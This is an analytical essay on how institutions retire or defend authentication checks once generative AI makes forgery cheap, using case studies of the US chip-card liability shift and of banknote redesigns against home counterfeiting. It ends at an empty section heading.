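# Retiring or defending the authentication practices that generative models undermine

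## What authentication practices prove, and what changes when forgery is cheap

An authentication practice is a routine by which an institution accepts a sign as proof of something it cannot check directly: who a person is, that a website visitor is human, that someone agreed to a contract, that an event took place, or that an applicant can do the work. A bank clerk compares the signature on a cheque with a specimen on file. An employer reimburses a taxi fare against a receipt, an insurer settles a claim on the basis of photographs of a dented door, and a magazine editor takes a finished short story as evidence that a person wrote it. People have always been able to fake these signs, but institutions could still accept them because faking them usually took more money, skill and time than it was worth. The forgery cost of a practice is the money, skill and time needed to produce a fake that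 passes. Generative models (AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) have lowered it for many signs at once.

Forgers are already using AI for routine paperwork. Gaetano (2026), in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*, reported that AI had become the most common way to fake receipts for expense claims. Until recently, people had relied on templates from dubious websites. O'Hanlon (2026), in *Aviva stops 'record levels of claims fraud' as AI is abused*, reported that the British insurer Aviva stopped record levels of claims fraud in 2025, with fraudsters making more use of AI-generated images and documents. The Aviva record is weaker evidence of a change in what forgers do, because an insurer also stops more fraud when its detection improves.

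### Why most possible forgeries never happen

Herley (2016) argued in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that a criminal who wants money will keep up an attack only while the average gain exceeds the cost. The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into cash as well as making the fake. Herley considers this cost the main limit on attackers. It helps to explain why most people ignore most security advice and come to no harm. In an example from *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a pet's name may occasionally give an attacker access to a bank account, but learning the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

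How the cost of an attack grows with the number of victims matters as much as its size. Herley calls attacks such as spam scalable because reaching twice as many people costs hardly more. When each victim takes separate work, the cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. Herley put labour-intensive impersonation in this second class, along with phishing emails that draw on research about the target. Generative models can now do much of that work. Ferrara (2026) points out in *The Generative AI Paradox* that conversational software can build rapport, adjust its tone and lead a victim through a fraud of several steps. This brings the cost of a fraud that once took a skilled person an afternoon closer to that of spam.

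Cheaper attempts also make more people worth attacking. In Herley's arithmetic, if one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim and a criminal must succeed once in every twenty attempts to break even, the criminal has to find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else. Such features are rare. If each attempt costs a hundredth as much, one success in 2,000 is enough, and by the same arithmetic the feature need only be five times as common.

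The cost of running a language model at a given level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 over three years, according to figures in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025). The paper concludes that its own attacks, which included blackmail tailored to the victim, were still too expensive to profit from, but it expects that to change soon. It also concludes that ordinary people will probably need precautions that only officials, the wealthy and political dissidents needed before.

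The cost of forgery has fallen unevenly, though. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) found that underground sellers of false identity documents still appeared to rely mainly on templates and ordinary image editing, with generative AI in a minor supporting role. Even a perfect fake is not enough to steal money, because banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. Thieves therefore depend on "money mules", people who accept a reversible payment and send it on by an irreversible route. Herley cites the supply of mules, which voice cloning does not increase, as the real limit on the theft of bank passwords.

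### Five things a sign may prove

Whether a cheap fake does damage depends on what the institution was using the sign to establish. There are five possibilities.

| Function | What the institution wants to know | Everyday sign |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is this the person named on the account? | A voice on the phone, a face on a video call |
| Humanity | Is a person, and not a program, at the other end? | A solved puzzle on a web form |
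| Consent | Did this person agree to this? | A signature on a contract, a tapped button |
| Event | Did this happen, at this place and time? | A photograph of damage, a receipt |
| Ability or effort | Can this person do it, or did they take the trouble? | An essay, a cover letter, a letter to a legislator |

One sign can serve several of these functions, and the handwritten signature is the clearest example. The guide to the *Model Law on Electronic Commerce*, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drew up in the 1990s, lists what signatures do on paper. A signature identifies a person, gives certainty that the person took part in the signing, and ties them to the content of the document. Depending on the document, it may also record an intention to be bound, an endorsement of authorship, or the fact that someone was at a given place at a given time. The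 Model Law's rule for electronic substitutes covers only two of these functions, identifying the author and confirming that the author approved the content. An electronic method can therefore satisfy the rule without recording where the signer was.

Biometrics, the automated recognition of people by bodily or behavioural traits, is the kind of authentication most likely to identify someone without showing that they consented. In *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rules for logging in to government services, Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025) point out that a phone's front camera may well capture its owner's face while the owner is doing something else. A matching face therefore does not always show that the owner meant to log in, and in such cases the guidelines require a separate deliberate act, such as pressing a button.

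Ability and effort are harder to pin down, because institutions often relied on them without deciding to. In 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions after AI-generated stories swamped its editors. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, treats this as one case of a general pattern in which newspapers, courts, academic journals and legislatures had all depended on the difficulty of writing to keep volume down. Schneier and Sanders see no harm in a job seeker polishing a cover letter with AI, since wealthier applicants could always pay for help, but they object when an applicant uses it to lie about identity or experience. They welcome a citizen getting help to put an opinion to a representative, but condemn a lobbyist who generates many letters and passes them off as the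 views of individuals. Even honest AI help removes some information, because legislators can no longer judge from the number of letters roughly how many people cared enough to spend an evening writing one.

### Trusting the artifact and trusting the process

Ferrara distinguishes two reasons an institution may accept a piece of evidence. Under what he calls artifact-based trust, it accepts the evidence because it looks authentic. Under process-based trust, it accepts evidence that has come through authenticated procedures that someone can audit afterwards. An accounts department that examines a receipt's logo and paper is relying on the artifact. If it instead matches the claim against the card company's own record of the payment, it is relying on the process, and a more convincing fake receipt does not help the cheat.

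In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong joined what seemed to be a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues and then authorised large transfers to several accounts. Criminals had fabricated the meeting from publicly available video and voice recordings. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) puts the loss at about 25.6 million US dollars. The company's written approval steps may have been sound, but in practice they depended on the employee recognising faces and voices. Calling one of the supposed colleagues on a number already on file would have checked the request through a separate channel.

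Artifact-based trust also harms honest people. Once everyone knows that fakes are cheap to make, a person with something to hide can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, and Ferrara expects more such denials in high-profile disputes.

Process-based trust also depends partly on artifacts. A signed record doesn't help if someone tampered with the device at the moment of capture. Processes also have to let people back in after they lose a phone or a key. NIST's guidelines allow users to recover an account by repeating parts of the original identity check, which may well mean showing documents again. Attackers look for such openings, and they can deliberately trigger a fallback (the older check a system reverts to when the new one fails).

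### Four responses

When a sign becomes easy to fake, an institution can retire the practice of accepting it as proof, with or without a replacement. Temoshok and colleagues' guidelines bar voice comparison in logins to US government services, and banks face the same choice now that software can clone a customer's voice. Schneier and Sanders expect a similar change at magazines that want only human authors. They doubt that any editor or detector can keep telling human prose from generated prose, so they expect these magazines will have to limit submissions to writers they trust.

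Restricting a practice means continuing to accept the sign, but only for low stakes, with notice, an alternative and a plan to stop accepting it. The model is NIST's treatment of one login method, codes sent over the public telephone network, which it classes as "restricted". An organisation that uses this method must offer at least one unrestricted alternative, warn users of the risk, cover the added risks to them in its risk assessment, and write a migration plan for when the method becomes unacceptable. It must also acknowledge that the risk will probably grow, and stop using the method if the risk to any party is unacceptable. Restriction suits a sign that many people still depend on, but without a migration plan it is hard to distinguish from doing nothing.

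An institution reinforces a practice when it keeps the sign and adds a second check. If that check is separate from the sign, such as a cryptographic key on the person's device or a call back to a known number, an attacker has to defeat both. Xavier recommends this for any sensitive request that arrives by voice or video, while acknowledging that criminals can get around it, for example by repeatedly sending a user approval prompts until the user accepts one. A detector, by contrast, examines the same artifact that the forger has just improved. *Clarkesworld* reopened with a method of separating human from machine stories that its editors consider adequate, but the essay on Schneier on Security notes that nobody knows how long it will keep working.

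The remaining option is to protect the sign by outlawing the forgery, the forging tool or unlabelled synthetic output. A prohibition adds a risk of punishment for forgers but does not strengthen the check itself, so its effect depends on how often the authorities can trace a fake to its maker. Bans on tools are especially hard to enforce because capable models already run on a laptop.

Institutions can combine these responses. A legislature can prohibit a forgery while banks and courts strengthen their own checks against it. Strengthening one check can also cause displacement, in which fraud moves to a weaker check elsewhere.

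### Comparing the cost of keeping and retiring

A single inequality covers the choice between keeping a practice and retiring it. Keeping it costs more when

N × f × (b_old − b_new) × L > S + R

N is the number of times people use the practice each year, and f is the share of those uses that are attacks, so N × f is the number of attacks a year. The bypass rate b is the share of forgeries that a check accepts as genuine, with b_old for the present check and b_new for its replacement. L is the loss from one successful attack. The left side is therefore the yearly loss that the replacement would prevent. On the right, S is what the old practice saves each year, for example in staff time or shorter queues, and R is the yearly cost of replacing it, with purchase and enrolment spread over the life of the new system. No expense should be counted in both S and R.

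The inequality rearranges a standard security budgeting calculation. *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), from ENISA, the EU's network and information security agency, multiplies the expected number of incidents a year by the loss from each, then by the share of that loss a measure would prevent, and compares the result with the cost of the measure. Here the expected number of incidents is N × f × b_old, and the share prevented is (b_old − b_new) / b_old. Multiplying these together and then by L gives the left side of the inequality.

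Cheap forgery raises f by making more attempts worthwhile, and better fakes raise b_old. L may fall because smaller sums become worth pursuing. If the replacement relies on another artifact that models can imitate, b_new rises along with b_old and the institution gains little by switching.

The bypass rate in the inequality is the rate at which deliberate imitations succeed. For biometric systems, NIST's guidelines set a target of under 7 per cent for that rate. They also require a system to accept the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 comparisons, but that limit applies to strangers who make no effort to imitate the user. Using it as the bypass rate would make almost any biometric seem worth keeping.

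ENISA warns that such calculations are easy to manipulate because nobody knows the inputs precisely, so a vendor can justify a price ten times higher by quoting an attack rate ten times higher. It advises organisations to prefer their own incident records to vendors' studies. That is sensible in a stable environment, but when forgery is getting cheaper, past records reflect older fakes that cost more to make, and they will tend to understate both f and b_old.

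The inequality omits some harms, including harm to people whom the replacement shuts out, such as a customer without a smartphone when the new check is an app. Ferrara warns that heavier verification falls hardest on those who lack legal help, specialised tools or a verified identity, and NIST requires an alternative to every biometric check.

False rejections, in which a check refuses a genuine person or item, are also missing. Genuine uses normally far outnumber attacks, so even a low false rejection rate can affect many people. NIST's target for biometrics is a rate below 5 per cent, which still allows nearly 50 refusals in 1,000 genuine attempts. NIST accepts this because a refused user can usually try again or log in another way, but a student whose essay a detector wrongly flags may not get a second attempt.

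The inequality also doesn't specify who bears the losses. Temoshok and colleagues note that the risk of an authentication error typically falls on several parties, including the organisation that runs the check, others that rely on its result, and the user. If the deciding institution counts only its own losses in L, it may keep a weak check that it would retire if it also counted its customers' losses. A bank that refunds defrauded customers bears most of L itself, but one that refuses refunds can keep the check while its customers bear the losses.

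## Payment cards: from stripe and signature to chip

Payment cards went through a similar transition before generative models existed. For decades, shops relied on a card's magnetic stripe to show that it was genuine, and on the customer's signature to show that the right person was using it and had agreed to the amount. Criminals learned to copy the stripe, and shops stopped checking signatures. The card networks, companies such as Visa and Mastercard that carry payments between a shop's bank and a customer's, have since moved most purchases to chips and stopped requiring signatures. In the United States they did so without a legal mandate. They also left the stripe on the card as a backup, which limited what the chip could achieve.

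### Fixed data and one-time codes

A magnetic stripe is a strip of recording tape that holds the card's account details. It came out of work at IBM in the 1960s and replaced carbon-paper imprints and monthly lists of bad account numbers (Hyman, 2026, *Swiping left on magnetic stripes*). The data on the stripe never change, so anyone who reads them once can write them onto another card, and a terminal cannot tell the copy from the original. Criminals collect the data by "skimming", or hiding a reader in a cash machine, shop terminal or fuel pump.

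The chip in a payment card is a small processor that uses a secret key to produce a new code for each payment. The customer's bank checks the code before approving the payment. The key stays inside the chip, so a thief who records one payment gets a code that will not work again, and must extract the key to make a usable copy of the card. The standard for chip cards is called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa.

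The chip authenticates the card but not the person holding it. Most countries therefore paired it with a PIN, which only the cardholder should know.

### Making merchants pay for fraud on the stripe

The United Kingdom began moving to chip cards in 2002 and had nearly finished by 2006. France completed a national rollout in the same year. Governments often drove such changes, but in the United States the card networks drove them through their own rules.

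Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally paid for fraud in shops. A shop that swiped a cloned card usually kept the payment, so it had little reason to buy a new terminal. In the inequality for keeping or retiring a practice, the loss L fell on the banks, while the shops would have paid much of the replacement cost R.

In 2011 and 2012 the networks announced that, from 1 October 2015, a merchant would pay for counterfeit fraud if the issuer had put a chip on the card and the merchant had no terminal to read it. Otherwise, the issuer would generally go on paying. Merchants could still swipe cards if they were willing to bear the fraud losses.

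Issuers already had a way to collect the money. When a customer reports a payment they did not make, the issuer can start a "chargeback", which takes the money back out of the merchant's account unless the merchant successfully disputes it. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) compared payment processors' records for the year to September 2014 with those for the year from October 2015. Merchants' losses to in-person fraud on signature-based payments rose from 1.02 to 6.88 basis points, or from about $1 to about $7 in every $10,000 of sales. In the second year they lost 9.24 basis points on swiped payments and 0.02 on chip payments.

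The paper attributes most of the increase to the new rule, because total fraud on swiped payments did not rise over the same period. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, since the processors it covers handled only 20 to 30 per cent of signature-based payments and were not all the same firms in both years, but this matters little given the large gap between 9.24 and 0.02.

Merchants with more to lose on swiped payments moved to chip faster. Department stores lost 25.43 basis points on swiped payments and took 32 per cent of their in-person sales by chip, while restaurants lost 2.99 basis points and took 13 per cent of their sales by chip. Petrol stations, for which the networks had set a later date of October 2020, took 1 per cent. Incentives may not explain all of this, since large merchants probably also found it easier to get their terminals certified.

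Certification was the main flaw in the rollout. A new terminal could not process chip payments until it had passed a test, and merchants had to wait their turn for testing. As a result, some small and mid-sized merchants that had bought the equipment in time still had to pay for counterfeit fraud. Visa eventually gave some relief, barring chargebacks for counterfeit fraud under $25 from July 2016 and limiting the number of these chargebacks per account from that October.

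The share of in-person payments made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from under 5 per cent in 2015 to nearly 90 per cent in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards. For prepaid cards, which hold a sum loaded in advance, it reached only 60 per cent.

### Counterfeit fraud after the change

In 2025 Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, published two briefings on how fraud changed. They cover non-prepaid debit cards and use figures that large issuers reported to the Federal Reserve Board every two years from 2011 to 2021. Those issuers account for more than two-thirds of the value of such payments. The briefings omit credit cards because nobody has published comparable estimates for them since 2016. Hayashi also had to assume that the large issuers' payments were split between shops and remote sales in the same proportions as the whole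 industry's, and that all fraud with lost or stolen cards took place in person.

The briefings distinguish two kinds of debit network. Dual-message networks, such as Visa, Mastercard and Discover, send one message to authorise a payment and another to settle it. They share their infrastructure with credit cards and traditionally relied on signatures. Single-message networks, such as STAR, NYCE and Pulse, use one message for both. They grew out of cash machine networks and traditionally relied on PINs. US rules require every debit card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks.

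The table shows fraud as a share of the value of in-person payments, in basis points. The figures for Australia and France include credit cards.

| Type of fraud | US dual-message, 2015 | US dual-message, 2021 | US single-message, 2015 | US single-message, 2021 | Australia and France, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit card | 9.0 | 9.1 | 3.2 | 1.7 | about 0.1 |
| Lost or stolen card | 1.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 | about 1.6 | under 1 |

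On dual-message networks, counterfeit fraud fell to 6.6 basis points in 2017 and then returned to its starting level. On single-message networks, it rose to 4.4 basis points in 2017 before falling by more than half. After six years of chip cards, the largest US networks had a counterfeit fraud rate about 90 times that of Australia or France.

### Falling back to the stripe

Almost every US chip card still carried a stripe, and terminals still accepted it. A terminal that cannot read a chip can take the payment from the stripe instead, which the industry calls a fallback transaction. A criminal can skim a card, write its data to the stripe of a counterfeit and damage the counterfeit's chip so that the terminal asks for a swipe. The counterfeit also works at any shop without a chip reader.

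Even if few payments are still swiped, they can account for a lot of fraud. If a tenth of the money still moved by stripe and all counterfeit fraud fell on that tenth, an overall rate of 9.1 basis points would mean about 0.9 per cent of the swiped money was fraudulent. The *US Payments Forum Spring Market Snapshot* (2025) puts fraud on fallback transactions at ten times the rate on chip payments.

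Hayashi says only that skimming "may partially explain" the rise in counterfeit fraud between 2017 and 2021. The best data on skimming, from the analytics company FICO, show a large increase in compromised cards in 2022 and 2023, after Hayashi's figures end. The briefing shows that counterfeit fraud did not fall on dual-message networks, but it does not establish why.

The liability rule may have made it harder to end fallback to the magnetic stripe. Merchants pay for counterfeit fraud at terminals that cannot read chips, but issuers generally pay when a chip terminal falls back to the stripe. Once a shop had bought a chip terminal, it had little financial reason to refuse a swipe.

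### The end of the signature

When the large US card networks began moving to chip cards, they paired the chip with a signature. In 2018 they dropped the signature requirement without requiring a PIN instead.

By then signatures provided almost no security. *Credit Card Signatures Are Going Away Because They Were Useless* (Reisinger, 2018) describes customers scribbling a few lines on a keypad and nobody at the shop checking them. Mastercard had said the previous October that about 80 per cent of its in-store payments already needed no signature. The old check's bypass rate was probably close to 100 per cent, so dropping it reduced security very little and saved time at the till. The networks could drop the requirement by changing their own rules, though shops could still ask for a signature. Such a change is harder for ballots, cheques and contracts, where the law often governs signatures.

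Fraud with lost or stolen cards nevertheless almost tripled on dual-message networks between 2015 and 2021, from 1.6 to 4.5 basis points. The end of the signature probably contributed little, because hardly anyone checked signatures. The lack of a PIN is a more likely cause. Hayashi suggests that it may explain why US rates are higher than those abroad. The contrast with single-message networks also supports this explanation, although some of those networks have begun to waive the PIN for small purchases.

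A PIN is only a partial defence. In the United Kingdom, which adopted chip and PIN together, losses on lost or stolen cards rose faster than card spending, from £44.2 million in 2010 to £92.5 million in 2017, according to *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019). King found the increase surprising because a PIN is supposed to prevent this fraud.

### Displacement to online payments

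A chip protects a payment only when the card is physically present. Online and by telephone, the customer gives numbers, which a thief can do just as well. King studied three countries that had moved to chip cards earlier. In the United Kingdom, counterfeit fraud had fallen to £24.2 million by 2017, most of it on payments made in person abroad, while fraud on remote payments stood at £409.4 million. Australia's overall card fraud rate nearly doubled between 2010 and 2017, from 3.8 to 7.5 basis points, and remote payments accounted for 85 per cent of the losses in 2017.

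Fraud also moved within Australia. Shops switched to chips two or three years before cash machines had to, and counterfeit fraud rose after the liability shift because criminals took their cloned cards to the machines. In 2017, the year after the deadline for cash machines, counterfeit fraud fell to its lowest level since the migration.

France and Australia have also reduced their online fraud rates since the mid-2010s by using stronger customer checks. These include 3-D Secure, a protocol in which the card issuer confirms an online buyer's identity with a one-time password, a PIN or a biometric. By 2017, 73 per cent of French merchants supported it.

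Fraud moved online less in the United States than in countries that adopted chip cards earlier. In Hayashi's second Kansas City Fed briefing, remote fraud on dual-message networks rose from 14.3 to 16.9 basis points between 2013 and 2015, before the liability shift, then by roughly 2 basis points between 2015 and 2017 and again between 2017 and 2019. On single-message networks, it rose much faster before the shift than after it. Hayashi offers two possible reasons. Criminals could still swipe cloned cards and use stolen ones without a PIN, so they had less need to move online. American firms had also already adopted tools against online fraud, because online shopping was much bigger in 2015 than when other countries migrated in the 2000s. The data cannot show how much either reason mattered.

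Figures that include credit cards look more like displacement. King reports that between 2015 and 2016 the US rate for in-person fraud fell from 12.2 to 9.3 basis points, while the remote rate rose from 15.5 to 18.7. These figures cover only one year, and the remote rate on debit cards was already rising before the shift, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

Some criminals may have switched from card fraud to other kinds. In 2017, British banks began counting fraud in which criminals trick customers into sending the money themselves. Losses came to £236.0 million, nearly a quarter of all payment fraud that year. Without earlier figures, nobody can tell how much of this fraud was displaced from cards by chips, but more secure cards do not prevent it.

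### Who bore the losses

The shift moved the cost of fraud from issuers to merchants, as the networks intended, but cardholders also ended up paying more. By 2021, in-person fraud on dual-message networks cost merchants 7.9 basis points, issuers 4.3 and cardholders 2.5. Issuers' losses had fallen since 2015 even though total fraud had risen. On single-message networks, issuers still lost more than merchants, and both lost less than they had in 2017.

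US merchants generally pay for fraud in online card payments, but the issuer pays if the buyer has gone through 3-D Secure. Merchants have been slow to adopt 3-D Secure, and according to the U.S. Payments Forum, many use it only for sales they consider risky.

The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, published in December 2025, gives the most recent totals for large issuers' debit and prepaid cards, in shops and online.

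| Share of fraud losses | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Cardholders | under 1.8% | 21.8% |

Total losses rose from 7.8 to 17.6 basis points over the same years. The Federal Reserve attributes the merchants' larger share mostly to the growth of online shopping, so the liability shift explains only part of it. The rise for cardholders is harder to explain, because neither the law nor the networks' rules on customer protection changed between 2011 and 2021. Hayashi suggests that issuers may have become stricter about refunds, or customers slower to report fraud, but says the cause is unknown.

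Prepaid cards raise the cardholders' figure. Fraud on them reached 312.6 basis points in 2023, and cardholders bore 56.3 per cent of the losses. Most of the fraud involved the use of lost or stolen cards, which a chip without a PIN does not prevent.

In March 2016, a group of merchants led by a Florida retailer also sued the four big networks, alleging that they had broken antitrust law by imposing nearly identical rules on the same day. American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard settle merchant suit for nearly $200M* reports settlements totaling $231.7 million. The networks deny wrongdoing, and the liability rule remains in force. The court has not decided whether they broke any law (Digital Transactions, 2026). An industry that wants to retire a practice by agreement faces a legal risk, because the common date that makes the change work can also look like collusion.

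### Retiring the stripe itself

The fallback will go only when the stripe does. Mastercard announced in 2021 that it would phase it out, and Hyman gives the current timetable:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Banks in most markets may issue cards without a stripe |
| 2027 | US banks may do the same |
| 2029 | No new Mastercard credit or debit card has a stripe; from April, terminals and cash machines in most of the world may drop the reader |
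| 2033 | No Mastercard credit or debit card has a stripe |

Prepaid cards in the United States and Canada are exempt from the phase-out of the magnetic stripe, so the cards with the worst fraud rates can keep it longest. Some healthcare and prepaid systems still read only the stripe.

This is a firmer measure than the liability shift. In PaymentsJournal's *The End of the Payment Card Magstripe Is Also an EMV Mandate*, Linda Toth of Conexxus, a standards body for fuel retailers, calls it something like a mandate, because merchants could previously keep swiping cards if they accepted the risk. The change matters to petrol stations because replacing the readers in fuel pumps is expensive.

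Much of the remaining work involves machines that few people think of as payment terminals. Some cash machines need the stripe to begin a transaction, and some bank lobbies use it to unlock the door after hours. American Banker's *What magstripe card extinction means for banks* describes the risk to a bank of dropping the stripe early, which is that a customer stuck at a swipe-only garage kiosk will pay with a rival's card. John Drechny, who heads a merchants' trade group, argues in the article that a fixed date helps everyone move, because without one, firms keep supporting a technology that gets very little use.

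Mastercard's date applies only to Mastercard. Visa has not announced plans to remove the stripe, saying that some people and businesses may not yet have access to chips. Mastercard will still require terminals in the United States to keep a stripe reader as an option after April 2029, because Americans swipe more than people elsewhere.

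## Banknotes: defending a paper token against colour copiers and printers

Central banks also had to deal with cheap copying, but they kept the banknote and changed how they made it. A banknote proves only that a central bank issued it. A shop can't check it against an account or a customer's identity, so it must judge the note itself, usually in a second or two. Even so, counterfeits are rare. In 2025 authorities found 14 for every million genuine euro notes, according to the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026).

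### Forgery moves into the home

For centuries a good fake required an engraver, a press and suitable paper, and police had a chance of tracing an operation of that size. This changed in the 1980s, when offices acquired colour copiers, according to the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006), a study for the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints the dollar. Homes later acquired scanners, printers and image software. The council had warned of the threat in 1985, 1987 and 1993.

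Digital equipment accounted for less than 1 per cent of the counterfeits detected in the United States in 1995 and 54 per cent by 2005. Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) gives a later Secret Service figure of nearly 60 per cent of the $88.7 million recovered in a year. The council described the typical hobbyist as a young adult who printed a few notes at a time and spent them in person.

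Over the decade to 2005, however, the value of fakes passed in the United States stayed at roughly $40 million to $50 million a year. Cheap printing changed who made the fakes more than it changed their total value.

### Redesigning the note

A scanner records the light that a flat surface reflects, and a printer reproduces that image in fixed colours. From 1990 the United States added features to its notes that this process cannot reproduce. A watermark appears only when light shines through the paper. A plastic security thread inside the paper has different text and a different position for each denomination. Colour-shifting ink changes colour as the note tilts. Genuine notes also have slightly raised ink, which people can feel.

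These features help only if someone looks for them. In 2001 and 2002 the Bureau of Engraving and Printing asked 1,423 people, including cashiers and bank tellers, how they spotted fakes. They most often looked closer because of a note's colour, which is also what a home printer copies best. The National Research Council concluded that the printed image on US notes no longer gave enough protection by itself.

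Some forgers started with genuine paper. Nextgov describes a woman who scrubbed the ink off $5 notes with degreaser and a toothbrush, then printed $50 and $100 designs on them. Such a note feels genuine, but any thread or watermark in it is still that of the original denomination.

Australia replaced paper notes with polymer (plastic) ones, issuing the first in 1988 and a full series between 1992 and 1996, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2017). The counterfeiting rate had reached 16 per million notes by 1996 and then fell. It began to rise again around 2010 as forgers learned to print on plastic, and it peaked at 27 per million in 2015. The first polymer series had therefore protected Australia for about 15 years. The bank's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2022) reports that about 60 per cent of counterfeits were printed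 on polymer, up from just over 20 per cent a decade earlier. A second series, which the bank finished rolling out in 2020, has stronger security features.

### The criminal law

In Britain, the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 covers making, passing and possessing fake notes, as well as holding equipment with the intention of making them. The maximum sentence is ten years. The Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes* also sets out limits on reproductions not meant to be spent. Film props, for example, may not show a note on both sides or match its size. Nearly every country forbids possessing or spending counterfeits, and anyone who receives one must hand it over without compensation.

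The police have had most success against large producers. In Australia, the closure of several big operations explains most of the fall in counterfeiting between 2015 and 2019. The police have a harder time with people who print a few notes at home and keep no stock. In 2005 the value of fakes passed in the United States was about four times the value that the authorities seized before anyone could spend them. Abroad, where professionals dominated, the ratio was reversed.

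### Blocking the copy inside the machine

In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, authorised work on a system to stop personal computers from copying banknotes. The Bank for International Settlements announced the result, the Counterfeit Deterrence System, in *Central banks and technology industry join combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which developed the system, says it now has 36 member institutions.

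Central banks embed a digital watermark in a banknote's artwork. Copiers, scanners and image programs that support the system recognise the mark, stop the job and alert the user. Digimarc supplies the watermark technology under a contract that runs to the end of 2029, according to Currency News. Several leading hardware and software makers adopted the system voluntarily. The CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the system does not track users or noticeably slow their machines.

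The National Research Council thought such blocks deterred casual forgers but would not stop determined ones, because people share ways round them online. Home printing's share of US counterfeits rose over the decade after 2004. We can't tell from this how many people gave up when a copier refused the job, so the effect of the blocks is uncertain.

### What the defence costs

The Federal Reserve pays for the printing of US notes, and its *2025 Currency Budget* (2025) lists some of the costs. The lifetime budget for note production equipment is $1,265.0 million. The next family of notes needs new materials and machines, though some of the equipment would probably have needed replacing anyway. The 2025 budget also includes $24.7 million for developing notes, $7.1 million for public education and $6.3 million for analysing counterfeit threats. The Federal Reserve added the last item because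 other agencies that had helped with this analysis were moving resources elsewhere. It planned to release the first of the new notes, a $10, in 2026 and another denomination about every two years after that.

Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, puts the value of counterfeits passed in fiscal year 2023 at $102 million, or about 30 cents per US resident. Even if new notes stopped all of these counterfeits, the equipment alone would take about 12 years to pay for itself.

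The stronger reason to spend the money is that counterfeiting may lead people to stop accepting the notes. When counterfeit Canadian $100 notes reached 300 per million, as many as 11 per cent of merchants stopped taking the denomination. The inequality for keeping or retiring a practice omits this loss, because L is only the direct cost of each successful fake.

### Does falling cash use explain the result?

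| Currency | Earlier counterfeits per million notes | Latest counterfeits per million notes |
|---|---|---|
| Euro | 65 (mid-2000s) | 14 (2025) |
| Pound sterling | 160 (mid-2000s) | about 41 (2025) |
| Australian dollar | 27 (2015) | 9 (2021) |
| US $100 notes processed by the Federal Reserve | 56.7 (1996) | 7.6 (2023) |

The earlier euro and sterling figures are estimates that an expert from De La Rue, a banknote printer, gave to the National Research Council. They may not have been calculated exactly as the central banks calculate theirs.

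Falling cash use could have produced some of these declines, because fewer cash sales give forgers fewer chances to pass a note. When people store notes instead of spending them, the number of genuine notes in circulation also grows, which lowers the counterfeit rate even if shops see as many fakes as before. Judson's figures show this second effect. The value of counterfeits passed in the United States rose from $39.7 million in 2000 to $102.0 million in 2023, but currency in circulation grew faster.

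The Federal Reserve's own detection rate is a better test because it covers notes that banks send in, not those that people keep at home. For $100 notes, it fell from 56.7 counterfeits per million in 1996 to 21.1 in 2004, while redesigned notes were replacing old ones. Nearly three-quarters of the decline from 1996 to 2023 had happened by 2004, well before the pandemic cut cash payments. Better screening at commercial banks would also have lowered the rate, so the redesign may not explain the whole decline.

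The Reserve Bank of Australia tried to separate the causes statistically. It measured cash use by the value of notes deposited at cash depots, and each extra billion dollars deposited in a month went with about 100 more counterfeits. Lockdowns reduced detections by about 7 per cent. With cash use held constant, a rise of 10 percentage points in the new series' share of $50 or $100 notes reduced detections by about 70 a month, or 5 per cent. The new series had no measurable effect on detections of smaller notes. The method adjusts for police work only through yearly effects common to all denominations. If police closed a ring that specialised in $50 notes while the new $50 was spreading, the method would attribute the resulting fall in counterfeits to the new note.

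By 2022 the Reserve Bank had found only about 50 counterfeits of the new series, all of poor quality, although new notes made up almost half of the $50 notes in circulation. It had received around 17,000 counterfeits in 2021 alone. A decline in cash use affects old and new notes alike, so it cannot explain why forgers copied the old ones almost exclusively.

Falling cash use probably explains more of the recent European counterfeiting figures. Eunews' *False euros on the rise* (2025) reports that the ECB described counterfeit numbers as exceptionally low after the pandemic. The count rose to 554,000 in 2024, then fell to 444,000 in 2025. The Bank of England lists electronic payments, polymer notes, the withdrawal of paper notes and police work among the reasons counterfeiting has fallen in Britain since 2019.

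Annual counts are also volatile. British detections rose from 99,000 in 2024, the lowest in more than 30 years, to 200,000 in 2025, according to Bira (2026), a retailers' association. *Kontanter er populære* (Rønn, 2026) reports more Danish police cases in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. A single operation can change a national total, and one was the main reason Victoria accounted for about half of Australian detections over two years.

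### Conditions for a successful defence

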